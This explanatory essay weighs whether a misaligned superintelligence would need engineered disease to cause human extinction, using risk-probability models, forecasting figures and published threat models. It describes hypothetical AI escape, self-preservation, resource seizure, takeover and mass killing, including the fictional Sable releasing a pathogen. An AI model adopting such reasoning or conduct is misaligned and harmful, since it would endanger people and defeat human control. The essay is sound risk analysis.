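# Would a misaligned superintelligence need biological weapons to cause human extinction?

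## The question and the terms it needs

Researchers who study catastrophic risk worry that artificial intelligence (AI) might one day escape human control, and that biotechnology might let someone start a pandemic far worse than any on record. Both worries apply to engineered disease, meaning disease caused by an agent that someone has deliberately designed or altered to do harm. People could use AI to help them cause such a disease, and an AI hostile to humanity might cause one by itself. Informed people disagree widely about how much of the total danger from AI involves disease.

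On 10 October 2023, a user called Benevolent_Rain posted a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good: "AI+bio cannot be half of AI catastrophe risk, right?" Benevolent_Rain kept hearing prominent people mention AI-assisted biological attacks in talks about AI safety, but could find no attempt to estimate their share of AI risk. A rough calculation using forecasts from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, gave a share of almost half, which Benevolent_Rain thought suspiciously high.

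The forum writer titotal replied that the two risks overlap by nearly 100% in the near and medium term. David Manheim, who works on biological risk, took the opposite view, writing that if a misaligned superintelligence wants to kill us, "the specific method isn't really a limiting factor".

These answers conflict less directly than they seem. titotal was talking about the next few decades and does not believe in an intelligence explosion, the idea that AI could improve itself very quickly to far beyond human level. Manheim was talking about what happens if an AI that capable does arrive. They do disagree about the near term, where Manheim doubts that disease could cause extinction at all. But much of the disagreement comes from people using the same words for different AIs and different disasters.

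### What the words cover

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, including science and strategy. A program that beats every grandmaster at chess but can do nothing else is not a superintelligence. Manheim borrows two possible routes to superintelligence from the philosopher Nick Bostrom: an AI that thinks about as well as a person could run enormously faster, or a huge number of such AIs could work together. Either would count as superintelligent if its overall performance were high enough, even though a clever human could do any single step of its reasoning.

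An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals that conflict with what its developers and humanity want. Incompetence is a separate problem, though the two are easily confused. If a chess program built to win loses to mediocre players, it is bad at chess, but its losses are not evidence about its goals. Superintelligence does not imply misalignment either. An AI could outthink every scientist alive and still do only what people would approve of, which is roughly what the companies building these systems hope for.

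Extinction means the death of every human being. A catastrophe here means a disaster that kills a large part of humanity but leaves survivors. A pandemic that killed 90% of people would be the worst event in history, but it would be a catastrophe rather than extinction because about 800 million people would survive, roughly the world's population in 1750.

Forecasters often blur this distinction because they need thresholds they can check. The Metaculus questions behind the sum above count any event that cuts the human population by at least 10% within five years as a catastrophe. They treat a cut of 95% as near-extinction, though it would leave some 400 million people. Other forecasting questions count humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remain. The choice of threshold matters a lot for disease. On one undated copy of the Metaculus page, forecasters gave a 65% chance that an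 AI catastrophe, if one happened, would reduce the population by 95% or more, compared with 8% for a biological catastrophe. These are crowd guesses about events with no track record, so the exact figures deserve little weight. They also don't cover how an AI would cause the catastrophe. Still, the gap suggests that the forecasters thought most biological catastrophes would fall far short of killing everyone.

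Loss of control is a state in which humans can no longer stop or correct AI systems that hold decisive power. It can happen without any deaths, since AI systems could rule people without killing them. Extinction can also happen without loss of control, for example if people spread a lethal disease with the help of an AI that obeyed them throughout.

The philosopher Kirk-Giannini and his co-author Simon Goldstein define a misalignment catastrophe as one that results "from humans losing control over an AGI system". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work.) Their definition specifies how the disaster comes about but not how many people die. "Existential risk", or "x-risk", a common phrase in this debate, doesn't specify a death toll either. It covers extinction and any other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, such as endless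 rule by a hostile AI. Someone who puts existential risk from AI at 20% may therefore think extinction is less likely than that.

### Three cases that the debate merges

People who talk about "AI and bioweapons" may mean humans misusing AI, a misaligned AI of roughly human ability, or a misaligned superintelligence. An argument that works for one of these often fails for the others.

Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2025), in a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, distinguish misuse from misalignment by who the adversary is. In misuse it is the user, who instructs the AI to cause harm, while in misalignment it is the AI, which does things it knows its developer did not intend. Their other two categories are mistakes, where an AI does harm without realising it, and structural risks, where harm arises from the interaction of many parties and no single one is at fault.

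The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* (2024) defines misuse more broadly to include reckless deployment without adequate safeguards. By that definition, a careless company misuses AI even if it intends no harm. The narrower definition suits the question about disease better, because people fear that someone who wants a pandemic will get uplift from AI, meaning a greater ability to cause one.

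How bad misuse could get depends partly on how many such people exist. Successful biological attacks have been very rare, and Manheim said in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that anyone thinking about terrorism should first ask "why there is so little of it". The desire to kill everyone must be even rarer, since most terrorists have a cause and a people they mean to benefit. Another respondent to the forum question suggested that attacks of this kind arguably belong to the field of biological risk, with AI as one more tool.

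A misaligned AI of roughly human ability would have its own motive, so no human would need to want everyone dead. But it would face limits like those of a capable human organisation, and it could fail. It would need money, equipment, probably some human help, and time to work unnoticed. Such an AI would have good reason to prefer an existing method over one it would have to invent, so titotal's claim about disease fits this case best. For titotal, who does not expect what he calls "godlike AI", there may be no further case to consider. Manheim disagrees even here, and doubts that systems near human level could find a disease that killed everyone while people were actively trying to stop it. Their dispute is about biology and human resistance, and evidence could in principle help resolve it.

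Those who think the method hardly matters argue that the limits loosen or disappear for a misaligned superintelligence. A study of whether today's chatbots help novices with laboratory work is evidence about misuse, whatever its result, but very little evidence about what a superintelligence would need. Likewise, an argument that a superintelligence could find many ways to kill everyone doesn't apply to a terrorist group, which lacks that ability, so it gives no reason to worry less about one.

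The researcher Richard Ngo argues in *Reframing AGI Threat Models* against making misuse and misalignment the main way of sorting dangers, noting that in practice the two may lead to many of the same threats. He adds that the technical work overlaps, since a company will want to monitor its AI's behavior if it worries about misalignment and its users' behavior if it worries about misuse. His point is fair and applies well to disease, because a filter that removes a virus from indoor air is equally effective whoever released the virus.

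But a measure that lowers one of these two risks could raise the other. Kirk-Giannini discusses Yum's argument that aligning AI systems is likely to reduce safety on balance, because malicious people could put obedient systems to harmful use. Kirk-Giannini shares many of Yum's concerns, and the tradeoff is possible even if Yum's conclusion is wrong. Anyone estimating what share of the danger involves disease has to say which danger they mean.

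### Why an AI might want humans gone

Nobody in this debate needs to assume that an AI would hate people. Benjamin Todd's *Why AI won't do what we want by default* starts with how companies train AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The company sets a goal, watches for behaviour that appears to make progress towards it, and adjusts the system to produce more of that behaviour. The resulting system may not have goals in the way a person does, but it has them in the weaker sense that a chess program has the goal of winning, because its moves make a win more likely.

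Todd then argues that an AI trained to excel at long-term goals will probably learn to preserve itself, since it can't finish anything once it is switched off. This is an example of what writers call instrumental convergence, where very different final goals make the same intermediate steps useful. Acquiring resources is another of these steps, because more energy, materials and computers help with nearly any large project.

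Humans use land and energy that a misaligned superintelligence could put to its own purposes. They can also interfere with it by shutting it down, retraining it or building a rival with different goals. If the AI places no value on human life, killing everyone is one way to end both the competition and the interference. The forum respondent who wanted to count misuse as a biological risk expected that humans would die out "sooner or later" under such an AI, either because it sought control or because it was mostly indifferent to whether people existed.

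This reasoning gives more support to the claim that a misaligned AI would take control than to the claim that it would kill everyone. To prevent interference, an AI has to take away people's power to interfere, and it might manage that with everyone still alive. It would need a further reason to cause extinction, such as a use for the resources that keep people alive or a worry that a defeated population might recover. Reasonable people can doubt that a misaligned AI would go that far. The argument about biological weapons assumes an AI that wants every human dead and is about what means it would need.

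### What turns on the answer

Benevolent_Rain asked the question because grantmakers and people choosing careers have to divide money and effort between AI safety and biosecurity, the work of managing risks from biological agents. If a hostile AI could kill everyone only with disease, money spent on stopping pandemics would also protect against AI. If it had many other means, the case for biosecurity would have to rest on the pandemics that nature, accidents and human attackers might cause.

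Biosecurity work may be justified on its own. Ajeya (2025), in *Ajeya's Quick takes*, argued that a number of generalists should probably leave AI safety for biosecurity, even though she put existential risk from AI at about 20–30% and from biology at about 1–3%. Those estimates make the AI risk roughly 7 to 30 times larger. Moving would therefore reduce existential risk more only if the share of biological risk a person removed was more than that many times the share of AI risk they would have removed. She thought this plausible because few people work on biosecurity and much of what needs doing is straightforward.

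That argument doesn't rely on AI using disease. If good enough defences against pandemics would eliminate half of her estimated AI risk, they would reduce the total risk by another 10 to 15 percentage points, several times the whole biological risk she started with. The size of the overlap could therefore matter more to a grantmaker than the entire ordinary case for biosecurity. But the defences might eliminate less of the AI risk than that, since an AI that could not use disease might use something else.

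The other practical matter is what to tell the public. Most people have lived through a pandemic and can picture one much more easily than a superintelligence using unspecified means. After reading the replies, the questioner decided to keep using disease as an example and to add, where appropriate, that nobody knows how much of AI risk it accounts for.

In *Biorisk is an unhelpful analogy for AI risk*, posted in May 2024, Manheim argued that a pathogen has a well-defined target, the human body, while AI could do damage through computer systems, infrastructure, and social and economic life. There were also treaties, reporting standards and laboratory safety protocols for pandemics, but little comparable for AI at that time. He still thought the analogy could be useful to people who kept its limits in mind.

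Disease seems a fair example of what a hostile AI might do, as long as it is presented as only one example. Someone who thinks disease is the whole danger will reasonably ask for vaccines and tighter laboratory controls, but if Manheim is right, a superintelligence would still have plenty of other options.

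## What makes a risk disjunctive, and what closing one route is worth

Manheim's claim that the method hardly matters rests on a disjunctive argument, which holds that an outcome is likely because any one of several events would be enough to cause it. A burglar who can get in through the front door, the back door or a window needs only one of them to be unlocked. A conjunctive argument requires all of its parts to hold. To rob a safe, the burglar has to enter the house, find the safe and open it, and each step lowers his chances.

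In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala argues that most of the steps in an AI takeover can happen in several ways, each of which could be sufficient. He is replying to critics, who often say that takeover stories are conjunctive, since the AI must escape, become powerful and avoid detection, and the story fails if any step fails. He concludes that people who want to control AI systems have to deal with every pathway, because blocking one leaves the rest open.

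The same danger can be described as both disjunctive and conjunctive. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) starts from the ways humanity might survive, such as scientific barriers that stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or a ban on the research. Any one of these would be enough, so survival is disjunctive, and doom is conjunctive because it requires all of them to fail.

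So calling AI risk as a whole disjunctive isn't very informative. The argument about disease concerns one late step, where a hostile, highly capable AI already exists and is trying to kill everyone. At that step, the AI might have several means, each sufficient on its own.

### The value of closing one route

Call the routes 1 to n, and let p1 be the chance that route 1 would work if the AI tried it, p2 the chance for route 2, and so on. Route 1 fails with probability 1 − p1. If the routes are independent, meaning that learning whether one works gives no information about the others, the chance that they all fail is the product of the separate chances of failure. Extinction happens unless they all fail, so:

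risk = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2) … (1 − pn)

Now suppose that people close route k, which sets pk to zero. Write Q for the chance that all the other routes fail. The risk was 1 − (1 − pk)Q before and is 1 − Q afterwards. Subtracting gives the gain:

gain from closing route k = pk × Q

This is the chance that only route k would have worked. If another route would also have worked, closing route k does not prevent extinction.

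Two examples with invented numbers show how much the benefit of closing one route can vary. In the first, a hostile AI has five independent routes to extinction, including disease, and each has a 50% chance of working, so the total risk is 96.9%. A perfect defence against disease might be a huge achievement, but it would leave four routes and a risk of 93.75%, a reduction of about 3 percentage points.

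In the other example, disease still has a 50% chance of working, but each of the four other routes has only a 2% chance. The total risk is 53.9%, and closing the disease route cuts it to 7.8%. The same defence now removes 46 percentage points, or about six-sevenths of the risk.

Disease is equally dangerous in both examples, and only the danger from the other routes differs. Manheim and titotal disagree about how large that danger is, at least when the threat is a superintelligence. Someone could accept everything titotal says about the danger of engineered disease and still expect little benefit from closing that route, because they think the alternatives are dangerous too.

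The other routes can matter even if each is unlikely to work. If each of the four has a 10% chance of working instead of 2%, closing the disease route lowers the risk from 67% to 34%. At 20% each, it lowers the risk from 80% to 59%. Many weak alternatives can have a similar effect. With thirty other routes at 2% each, closing the disease route would still leave a risk of about 45%. An argument that disease is special therefore has to cover unknown routes as well as familiar ones.

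These percentages all assume that the hostile AI exists. If the chance of that were 10% (another invented figure), the 46 points in the second example would shrink to 4.6. That would still be more than the 1–3% Ajeya gave for all existential risk from biology.

Real defences will rarely reduce pk to zero. Sotala notes that how good an AI would have to be at biological attack to pose a major risk depends on how good the world is at biological defence, which suggests treating defence as a matter of degree. Lowering pk by some amount lowers the total by that amount times Q. In the second example, defences that cut the chance for disease from 50% to 25% would lower the total by about 23 percentage points.

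Closing a route also becomes more valuable as people close the others. With five routes at 50% each, closing the first reduces the risk by 3.1 percentage points. The next removes 6.3, then 12.5, then 25, and the last removes 50. Disease defences could therefore look nearly useless by themselves and still be an essential part of a programme that closed every route. This doesn't help much if nobody can identify some of the routes in advance, since such a programme could never be finished. Still, a small gain today is a weaker objection to biosecurity if people are making progress on the other routes.

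### The usual route and the necessary route

The formula applies to an attacker that can use every route. A hostile AI might have only one attempt, because a failed attack would alert people and get it shut down. Suppose disease would give it a 90% chance of success and the next best route 85%. It would pick disease every time it faced this choice.

If people made disease unworkable, the AI would use the other route and succeed 85% of the time. This switch is called substitution. Because of it, closing the disease route removes only 5 percentage points of risk, even though disease is the only route the AI ever uses in this example. An observer who saw all those attempts might conclude that disease was the whole problem, but it isn't a necessary route, which is one without which extinction would not happen.

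If an attacker has only one attempt, closing its best route reduces the risk by the difference between that route's chance of success and that of the second-best route. Closing any other route doesn't reduce the risk, because the attacker wouldn't have used it. The reduction from closing the best route could be large. If disease had a 90% chance of success and the next route had 3%, closing disease would cut the risk from 90% to 3%, and disease would be very close to necessary for extinction.

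To show that a hostile AI would need disease to cause extinction, someone would have to show that it would probably fail with its next choice. It isn't enough to show that the AI would choose disease because the tools already exist and the alternatives are slower or easier to notice.

Each route on the list should be a whole plan. An AI might, for example, plan to spread a disease and then attack the survivors. If the list counts "attacks on survivors" as a separate route, closing off disease may seem to leave that route open, even though the attacks were feasible only because most people were already dead. When the list contains whole plans, closing off disease removes every plan that needs it, including the combined ones. The gain is the chance that at least one of those plans would have worked while every plan without disease failed.

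### What the Metaculus sum can show

Benevolent_Rain's estimate that disease makes up almost half of AI risk used figures from Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series*, a set of Metaculus questions about what would cause a global catastrophe if one happened. The forecasters' probabilities at the time added up to 132%: 34% for AI, 30% for nuclear war, 27% for biotechnology, 21% for other causes, 11% for natural pandemics, 6% for climate change or attempts to engineer the climate, and 3% for nanotechnology.

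If every catastrophe had exactly one cause and the forecasts were consistent, the total would be 100%. Benevolent_Rain took the extra 32 points as a rough measure of how many catastrophes would count under two headings. Benevolent_Rain then guessed, and said it was a guess, that about half of the biotechnology figure would also count as AI catastrophes. Half of 27 is 13.5, which Benevolent_Rain rounded to "roughly 15%", and 15 is a little under half of 34.

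The answer of almost half therefore came mostly from guessing a half. The total of 132% barely constrained that guess, because it only required the guess to fit within 32 points. The total is consistent with a share of zero, if none of the biotechnology catastrophes involved AI, and with a share of 27 out of 34, or 79%, if all of them did.

The points above 100% may not be overlap. Different people answered different questions, and their forecasts need not agree. One copy of the biotechnology question had 219 forecasters, while Metaculus later showed 468 for the AI question and 77 for natural pandemics. The forecasts also change, and later copies put AI at 25%, biotechnology at 23% and natural pandemics at 9%. If the other four figures had stayed the same, the total would have dropped to 117%. That would have nearly halved the supposed overlap, even though nobody had learned whether an AI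 would use disease.

Another set of figures seems to support the opposite conclusion. In September 2023, forecasters cited in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* gave AI a 6.16% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3.39% chance of causing near-extinction. For biotechnology, the figures were 1.52% and 0.07%. An event in both categories can't be more likely than the rarer category, so at most 0.07 of AI's 3.39 percentage points for near-extinction, or about 2%, could also count as biotechnology. For catastrophes, the limit would be about a quarter.

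That bound depends on how forecasters classify disasters. A forecaster who expects an AI to kill everyone with a virus may well count this as an AI disaster and leave it out of the biotechnology forecast. In that case, the 0.07% excludes the cases Benevolent_Rain wanted to know about. The categories classify disasters by cause, so they don't reliably record the means a hostile AI would use.

Even if we knew exactly what share of AI catastrophes involve disease, we would know only how often an AI uses disease, not how much closing that route would reduce the risk. In the example of the AI with one attempt, that share is 100%, but closing the disease route lowers the risk only from 90% to 85%.

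### Routes that fail together

The formula for independent routes needs changing if every route requires the same precondition, because all the routes fail together when it is missing. A hostile goal is an obvious example. Another is the ability to operate without humans, one of four preconditions that researchers at the policy institute RAND list. An AI that depended on people to repair its computers would wreck its own plans by killing everyone, whichever weapon it used.

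*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes its pathways to catastrophe as neither mutually exclusive nor assumed to be independent. It gives no overall probability, partly because nobody has a good model of how the pathways depend on one another. It also notes that protective arrangements that look separate may fail together if they rely on the same communications or institutions, so counting them is less informative than finding out what they depend on. Routes to catastrophe may also share dependencies, so counting them has the same limitation.

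Dependence between routes can greatly change the total risk. If the same five routes, each 50% likely to work, all work or all fail together, the total risk is 50% rather than 96.9%, and closing one route doesn't reduce it.

A less extreme version is more realistic. Suppose the AI has a 60% chance of meeting the shared precondition, and that if it does, each of the five routes has a five-in-six chance of working, independently of the others. Each route still has a 50% chance overall, but the total risk is now just under 60%, because at least one route almost certainly works if the AI meets the precondition. Closing one route lowers the total by about 0.04 percentage points, compared with 3.1 when the routes were fully independent.

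So critics are right that the routes aren't independent, and the total risk may be much lower than a naive calculation would give. But that doesn't justify concentrating on disease. In this example, dependence makes closing a single route even less useful, and the effective approach is to attack the precondition.

Dependence can also have the opposite effect if it links only the alternatives. Suppose disease has a 50% chance of working and is independent of everything else, while the other four routes, also at 50%, all work or all fail together, perhaps because they require the same new technology. The total risk is 75%, and closing disease lowers it to 50%. That 25-point reduction is eight times as large as when all five routes were independent. This pattern could arise if a weaker AI could use disease but only a stronger one could use the alternatives.

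*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) has a formula that separates shared preconditions from routes, though its "doom" covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction:

p(doom) = p1p2p3 + p1p2(1 − p3)p4

In this formula, p1 is the chance that transformative AI arrives, and p2 is the chance that AI then takes over. The terms p3 and p4 correspond to two ways a takeover could end badly. The outcome is good only if the AI is both well aligned and corrigible, meaning open to correction. The formula equals p1p2 × [1 − (1 − p3)(1 − p4)], which is the earlier formula for two routes multiplied by the probability of their shared preconditions, p1p2.

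If all four terms are 50%, the risk is 18.75%. Closing one of the two bad paths lowers it to 12.5%, while halving the chance of a takeover lowers it to 9.4%. Reducing the probability of a shared precondition reduces the total risk from the routes that depend on it by the same proportion, however many there are. This is why the forum respondent who wanted to concentrate on not building such an AI thought less of the effort should go into defending against particular attacks.

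### Three lists that writers call disjunctive

A hostile AI's choice of weapons is only one way that AI risk could be disjunctive. The best-known lists of alternatives cover other things, and it is easy to apply their conclusions to weapons without noticing.

Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, a summary posted in February 2018, lists ways that an AI could gain power. He thought that people relied too much on one story, in which a research group builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. A story that specific gives critics plenty of details to attack, and it distracts from other possibilities.

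According to Sotala, an AI could become dangerous by improving itself very quickly, or many AIs could do so together. People could also hand over power gradually, or an AI could be exceptionally good at one or two "crucial capabilities". He gives biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation as examples, and says others no doubt exist. He separately lists ways the AI might come to act freely. It could escape, its owners could release it, or it could stay officially confined while people followed its advice so faithfully that it was in control.

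The items within each list are alternatives, but an AI needs at least one from each, because it must have a dangerous ability and be free to act on it. Defences against disease would weaken one of the crucial capabilities. Preventing AIs from acting freely would deal with all of them at once, although people would have to block several ways an AI could gain that freedom.

Sotala also uses a lower threshold for what counts as dangerous. Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" means a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Sotala adds "major strategic advantage", a lead large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, where a catastrophe means serious damage worldwide with ten million or more deaths.

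An AI might act with only the smaller advantage because it has rivals. If two AIs could each take over the world given enough time, either might do so while the other is still preparing. An AI may therefore act early, even with a poor chance of success, if waiting would make that chance worse. In one of Sotala's scenarios, several fairly weak AIs reason this way and do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

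This worry seems reasonable, but ten million deaths is roughly a tenth of one percent of humanity, so even if many routes lead to a major strategic advantage, few or none of them might lead to killing everyone.

*AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (So8res, 2022) lists ways that prevention could fail. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who posts as So8res, put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. He thought that most of the possible outcomes are ruin and that a lot has to go right to avoid it. He wrote the post because people kept assuming he expected catastrophe even though only a few outcomes led to it.

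He sorts the requirements into three groups. First, the world has to allow a good outcome, which requires a workable strategy for using advanced AI safely, a leading organisation that accepts it, enough time to carry it out, and no government obstructing it. Second, researchers have to solve the technical problem of alignment, which means seeing every lethal difficulty early enough to fix it. Third, the organisation that builds advanced AI first has to behave well. For example, its managers must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and its staff must keep the technology from leaking.

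None of Soares's requirements concerns how people would die, so they would all still stand if engineered disease were impossible. In the comments, titotal pointed out this gap, objecting that the post treats an early rogue AI's victory over humanity as nearly certain without stating this as a premise. He added that an AI could do things people don't want without causing extinction. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is so limited, especially at science, that an early AI should be able to win.

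That reply may be right, but it is a separate argument about capability. The disjunction in Soares's post supports the claim that people will probably fail to prevent a misaligned AI, not the claim that such an AI would have many ways to kill everyone.

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) define omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans and classify omnicides by who, if anyone, intended them. Their five categories, in order, are omnicides that nobody intended and those intended by a state, an institution, individuals or the AI itself. Every omnicide fits at least one category, and they assign any that fits several to the earliest.

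Under this rule, no event can fall into two categories, so the total probability of omnicide is the sum of the five categories' probabilities. Adding up the probabilities for different weapons would count some cases twice, because several weapons might work in the same situation.

The taxonomy illustrates each of its five categories with a story, and only one story explicitly includes engineered disease. In that story, a robotics company at war with governments releases pathogens, hoping to bargain with a vaccine that only it has. In the unintentional story, machines gradually take over the economy and farmland, and most people starve. In the story where the AI intends the killing, it first wins a war with the help of human allies and exterminates the survivors much later, when it no longer needs them. Because these stories are illustrations, the number that mention disease is not evidence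 of how likely disease is.

Critch and Tsimerman call it a tautology that "preventing all five pathways is logically necessary for human survival". It nearly is, though their definition includes events that leave a few people alive. But the number of methods to defend against can differ from the number of pathways. A state, a terrorist group and an AI could all use the same disease, so one defence would help in three categories. Or a single AI could have a dozen methods, all in one category.

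### Long lists and Soares's "dual" fallacy

Breaking an event into parts and combining their probabilities can produce an estimate that is far too high or far too low. The multiple-stage fallacy is making an event look very unlikely by splitting it into many stages, giving each a modest probability and multiplying. Ten stages at 70% each give less than 3%. The calculation is correct if each figure is the probability of that stage given that all the earlier ones have happened. People tend to forget this condition and so underestimate the probabilities of the later stages.

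Soares had warned others about the multiple-stage fallacy, which makes doom look too unlikely by multiplying the probabilities of the steps towards it. In the post, he imagines a reader accusing him of "the dual fallacy", in which survival looks too unlikely because he has multiplied the probabilities of everything that has to go right. If those things are correlated, survival is more likely than the product of their separate probabilities.

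He agrees that they are correlated. A civilisation that can solve one of these problems is probably more competent than he thought, and so more likely to solve the rest. He accepts that humanity's chance of survival is greater than the product, and that adding problems to his list can't push it below the chance that he is wrong about how competent humanity will be. He also says some requirements trade off against each other, since a good enough technical solution might make up for poor coordination.

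He answers that the common factor is itself in a bad state. His main example is the American government's early response to COVID-19, when by his account it banned private testing and told people not to use protective equipment. He thinks the pandemic was a fair test of some people's expectation that a frightening accident with AI would make everyone act sensibly.

This answer deals with the mathematical objection, but it also means that the long list supported the conclusion less than it appeared to, because the conclusion now depends mostly on one judgement about human competence. Someone more optimistic about that competence could accept every item on the list and reach a much lower probability of ruin. A government's handling of one pandemic is some evidence about human competence, but it seems a thin basis for going above 90%.

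Dependence between safeguards can also make doom more likely than it looks when doom requires all of them to fail. With four safeguards that each fail half the time, all four would fail about 6% of the time if their failures were independent, but 50% of the time if they always failed together. In *What are the odds?*, a commentary on Cappelen and colleagues, Grossi (2025) argues that the relationships between their layers of protection make doom more likely than one might first suppose, at least for someone with no reason to favour one possibility over another.

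A long list of weapons makes it easy to overestimate the total risk. If fifty speculative routes are independent and each has a 5% chance of working, there is a 92% chance that at least one works. If the true figure for each is 1%, the total is 39%. Hardly anyone can tell a 1% chance from a 5% chance for a technology that doesn't exist, so the length of the list ends up determining the estimate. As with Soares's list, a shared precondition also limits the total. If there is only a 30% chance that an AI could keep itself running without people, and it won't destroy itself, adding weapons can't raise the chance that it deliberately kills everyone above 30%.

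## Whether a superintelligence's method can be left unspecified

Every list of weapons leaves out the ones that nobody has invented. People who expect a superintelligence to win easily think those may be the ones that matter, so they argue from what such an AI could do in general and leave its method blank. Step by step, the argument is:

1. A superintelligence would find means of killing people that humans have not thought of.
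2. Humanity is vulnerable in many ways.
3. A superintelligence could gather the resources to exploit those vulnerabilities.
4. So closing any route that people can name would leave the risk of extinction nearly unchanged.

In the formula for independent routes, Q is the chance that every route except the closed one fails. If Q is 5%, a perfect defence against disease lowers the risk by at most 5 percentage points, however dangerous the disease. The argument is an attempt to show that Q is tiny without naming the other routes.

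Manheim's version on the forum relies mostly on the second and third premises. He wrote that humanity is vulnerable in so many ways that "patching one route seems irrelevant", and that a superintelligence built from cheap AGI could amass "effectively unlimited resources". When someone asked him which attacks could work better than spreading a disease and attacking the survivors, he replied that any of many things could let such an AI take over, but he didn't name one. He also said he didn't know how powerful an AI would have to be for this to be true.

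### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rely more on the first premise. In *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they defend leaving the method unspecified by comparing a superintelligence to the chess program Stockfish. In a game against Stockfish, they couldn't predict its moves, because that would require them to play at least as well as it does, but they could easily predict that it would win. They think that as AIs acting in the real world get smarter, it becomes harder to foresee what they will do but easier to foresee that they will get what they want.

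Predicting that a stronger chess player will win without predicting its moves can seem paradoxical, since the moves determine the result. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the rules determine what follows from each move, but neither people nor the chess engine Stockfish can work out all the consequences. A stronger player knows more of them. If it makes a move that looks strange to you, it has probably seen something you missed, which is a reason to be more pessimistic about your position.

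The Effective Altruism Forum post *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* extends the comparison to humanity as a whole. It describes a match in which all the world's grandmasters confer over one move a day against AlphaZero, which learned chess without studying human games. The writer would bet their life savings that AlphaZero would win 100 games before the grandmasters won one. Nobody has held such a match, but few chess players would take the other side of the bet.

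The comparison with Stockfish shows that someone can reasonably predict a result without knowing how it will come about. But we are confident that Stockfish would win because we have seen chess programs beat the best humans for about twenty years. No superintelligence has ever fought humanity, so confidence about the outcome of that contest needs a different basis.

Skill also isn't enough to win from every position. If Stockfish has only a king and a competent amateur has a king and a queen, the amateur will win. So we can sometimes predict that the better player will lose without knowing the moves. Whether humanity's fight with a superintelligence would resemble an even game or that endgame depends on the AI's resources, which are the subject of the third premise.

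Chess also has fixed rules, and both players see the whole board, so a program can try out millions of continuations and know exactly what position each would produce. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) acknowledges that the physical world, unlike a Go board, is too complex to simulate in full. An AI planning to kill everyone would have to guess how diseases, machines and several billion people would behave. People could also do things that no chess player can, like shutting down the computers their opponent is running on.

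Hidden information could hurt humans more than the AI, though. A chess player knows that the game has started, but people might not realise that an AI was hostile until it was too late to respond.

A reader on the site Understanding AI pointed out that chaos theory limits a superintelligence as it limits humans and squirrels, because in some systems tiny measurement errors grow into large prediction errors. Another reader replied that an AI could be far from perfect at prediction and still wipe out humanity. That seems right, since people drove many animals to extinction without being able to predict the weather a month ahead.

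An AI also doesn't have to be free of weaknesses to beat humans. In the discussion under *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, one commenter describes positions that humans understand and Stockfish doesn't, including puzzles hundreds of moves deep where a person can see the idea but the program can't find it among the possibilities. Stockfish still beats everyone. It can make a small mistake on move 20 and recover by move 40, but an AI that gets only one attempt at killing everyone may not be able to recover from a mistake.

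### The stories and what they are for

Yudkowsky does sometimes name a method. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, he says his usual example is nanotechnology, here meaning tiny machines that could build things, including copies of themselves, molecule by molecule. He calls this his "lower-bound model", meaning that he thinks it would work, so whatever a superintelligence actually did would be at least as effective. He uses it to illustrate his general claim that an AI with enough cognitive power, and even a modest channel of influence on the world, could easily become overpowering and stop depending on human infrastructure.

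Whether nanotechnology is feasible matters to Yudkowsky's argument, at least as he made it in 2022, though people often treat the example as a placeholder that needn't be feasible. He says that detailed analysis has identified "physically attainable lower bounds" on what nanotechnology could do, and that these are enough to support his point. That claim depends on feasibility, because a method that wouldn't work can't be a lower bound.

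Yudkowsky and Soares's book devotes one of its three parts to a story in which a company called Galvanic builds an AI called Sable. According to SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a study guide to the book, Sable escapes Galvanic's control, accumulates money and computers, and starts to worry that someone will build a rival. It isn't yet a superintelligence and still needs the world's infrastructure, so it uses an engineered disease to weaken humanity while keeping that infrastructure running. Six months after the outbreak, 10% of the world's population is dead. The survivors depend on copies of Sable for treatment, and robots replace the workers who died. The book's pandemic comes in several waves, according to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book with a 40-minute video version.

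The disease doesn't kill everyone, and three years after Sable left the laboratory, a shrinking number of people are still alive. Sable then works out how to improve itself, becomes a superintelligence and develops nanotechnology in about a week. Its industry grows so fast that the waste heat boils the oceans. Yudkowsky and Soares think the superintelligence would probably kill the remaining humans on purpose, but say people might instead die as a side effect of what it does to the planet.

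So in this story, disease helps a weaker AI gain control, and the superintelligence kills the remaining people by other means. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* suggests that the disease isn't essential even to the first part. It says that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have gone straight from the start of chapter 7 to the events of chapter 9, skipping the pandemic in chapter 8. It says the story takes a slower path because a faster one would have felt less plausible, and to show how many options an escaped AI would have.

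They are more committed to the ending. The book's website describes it as their "actual best guess according to what's physically possible". In a coda to the story, they say that only the ending, in which humanity loses, is a real prediction and that the rest is illustration. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, thought the story had appropriate caveats about being just an example.

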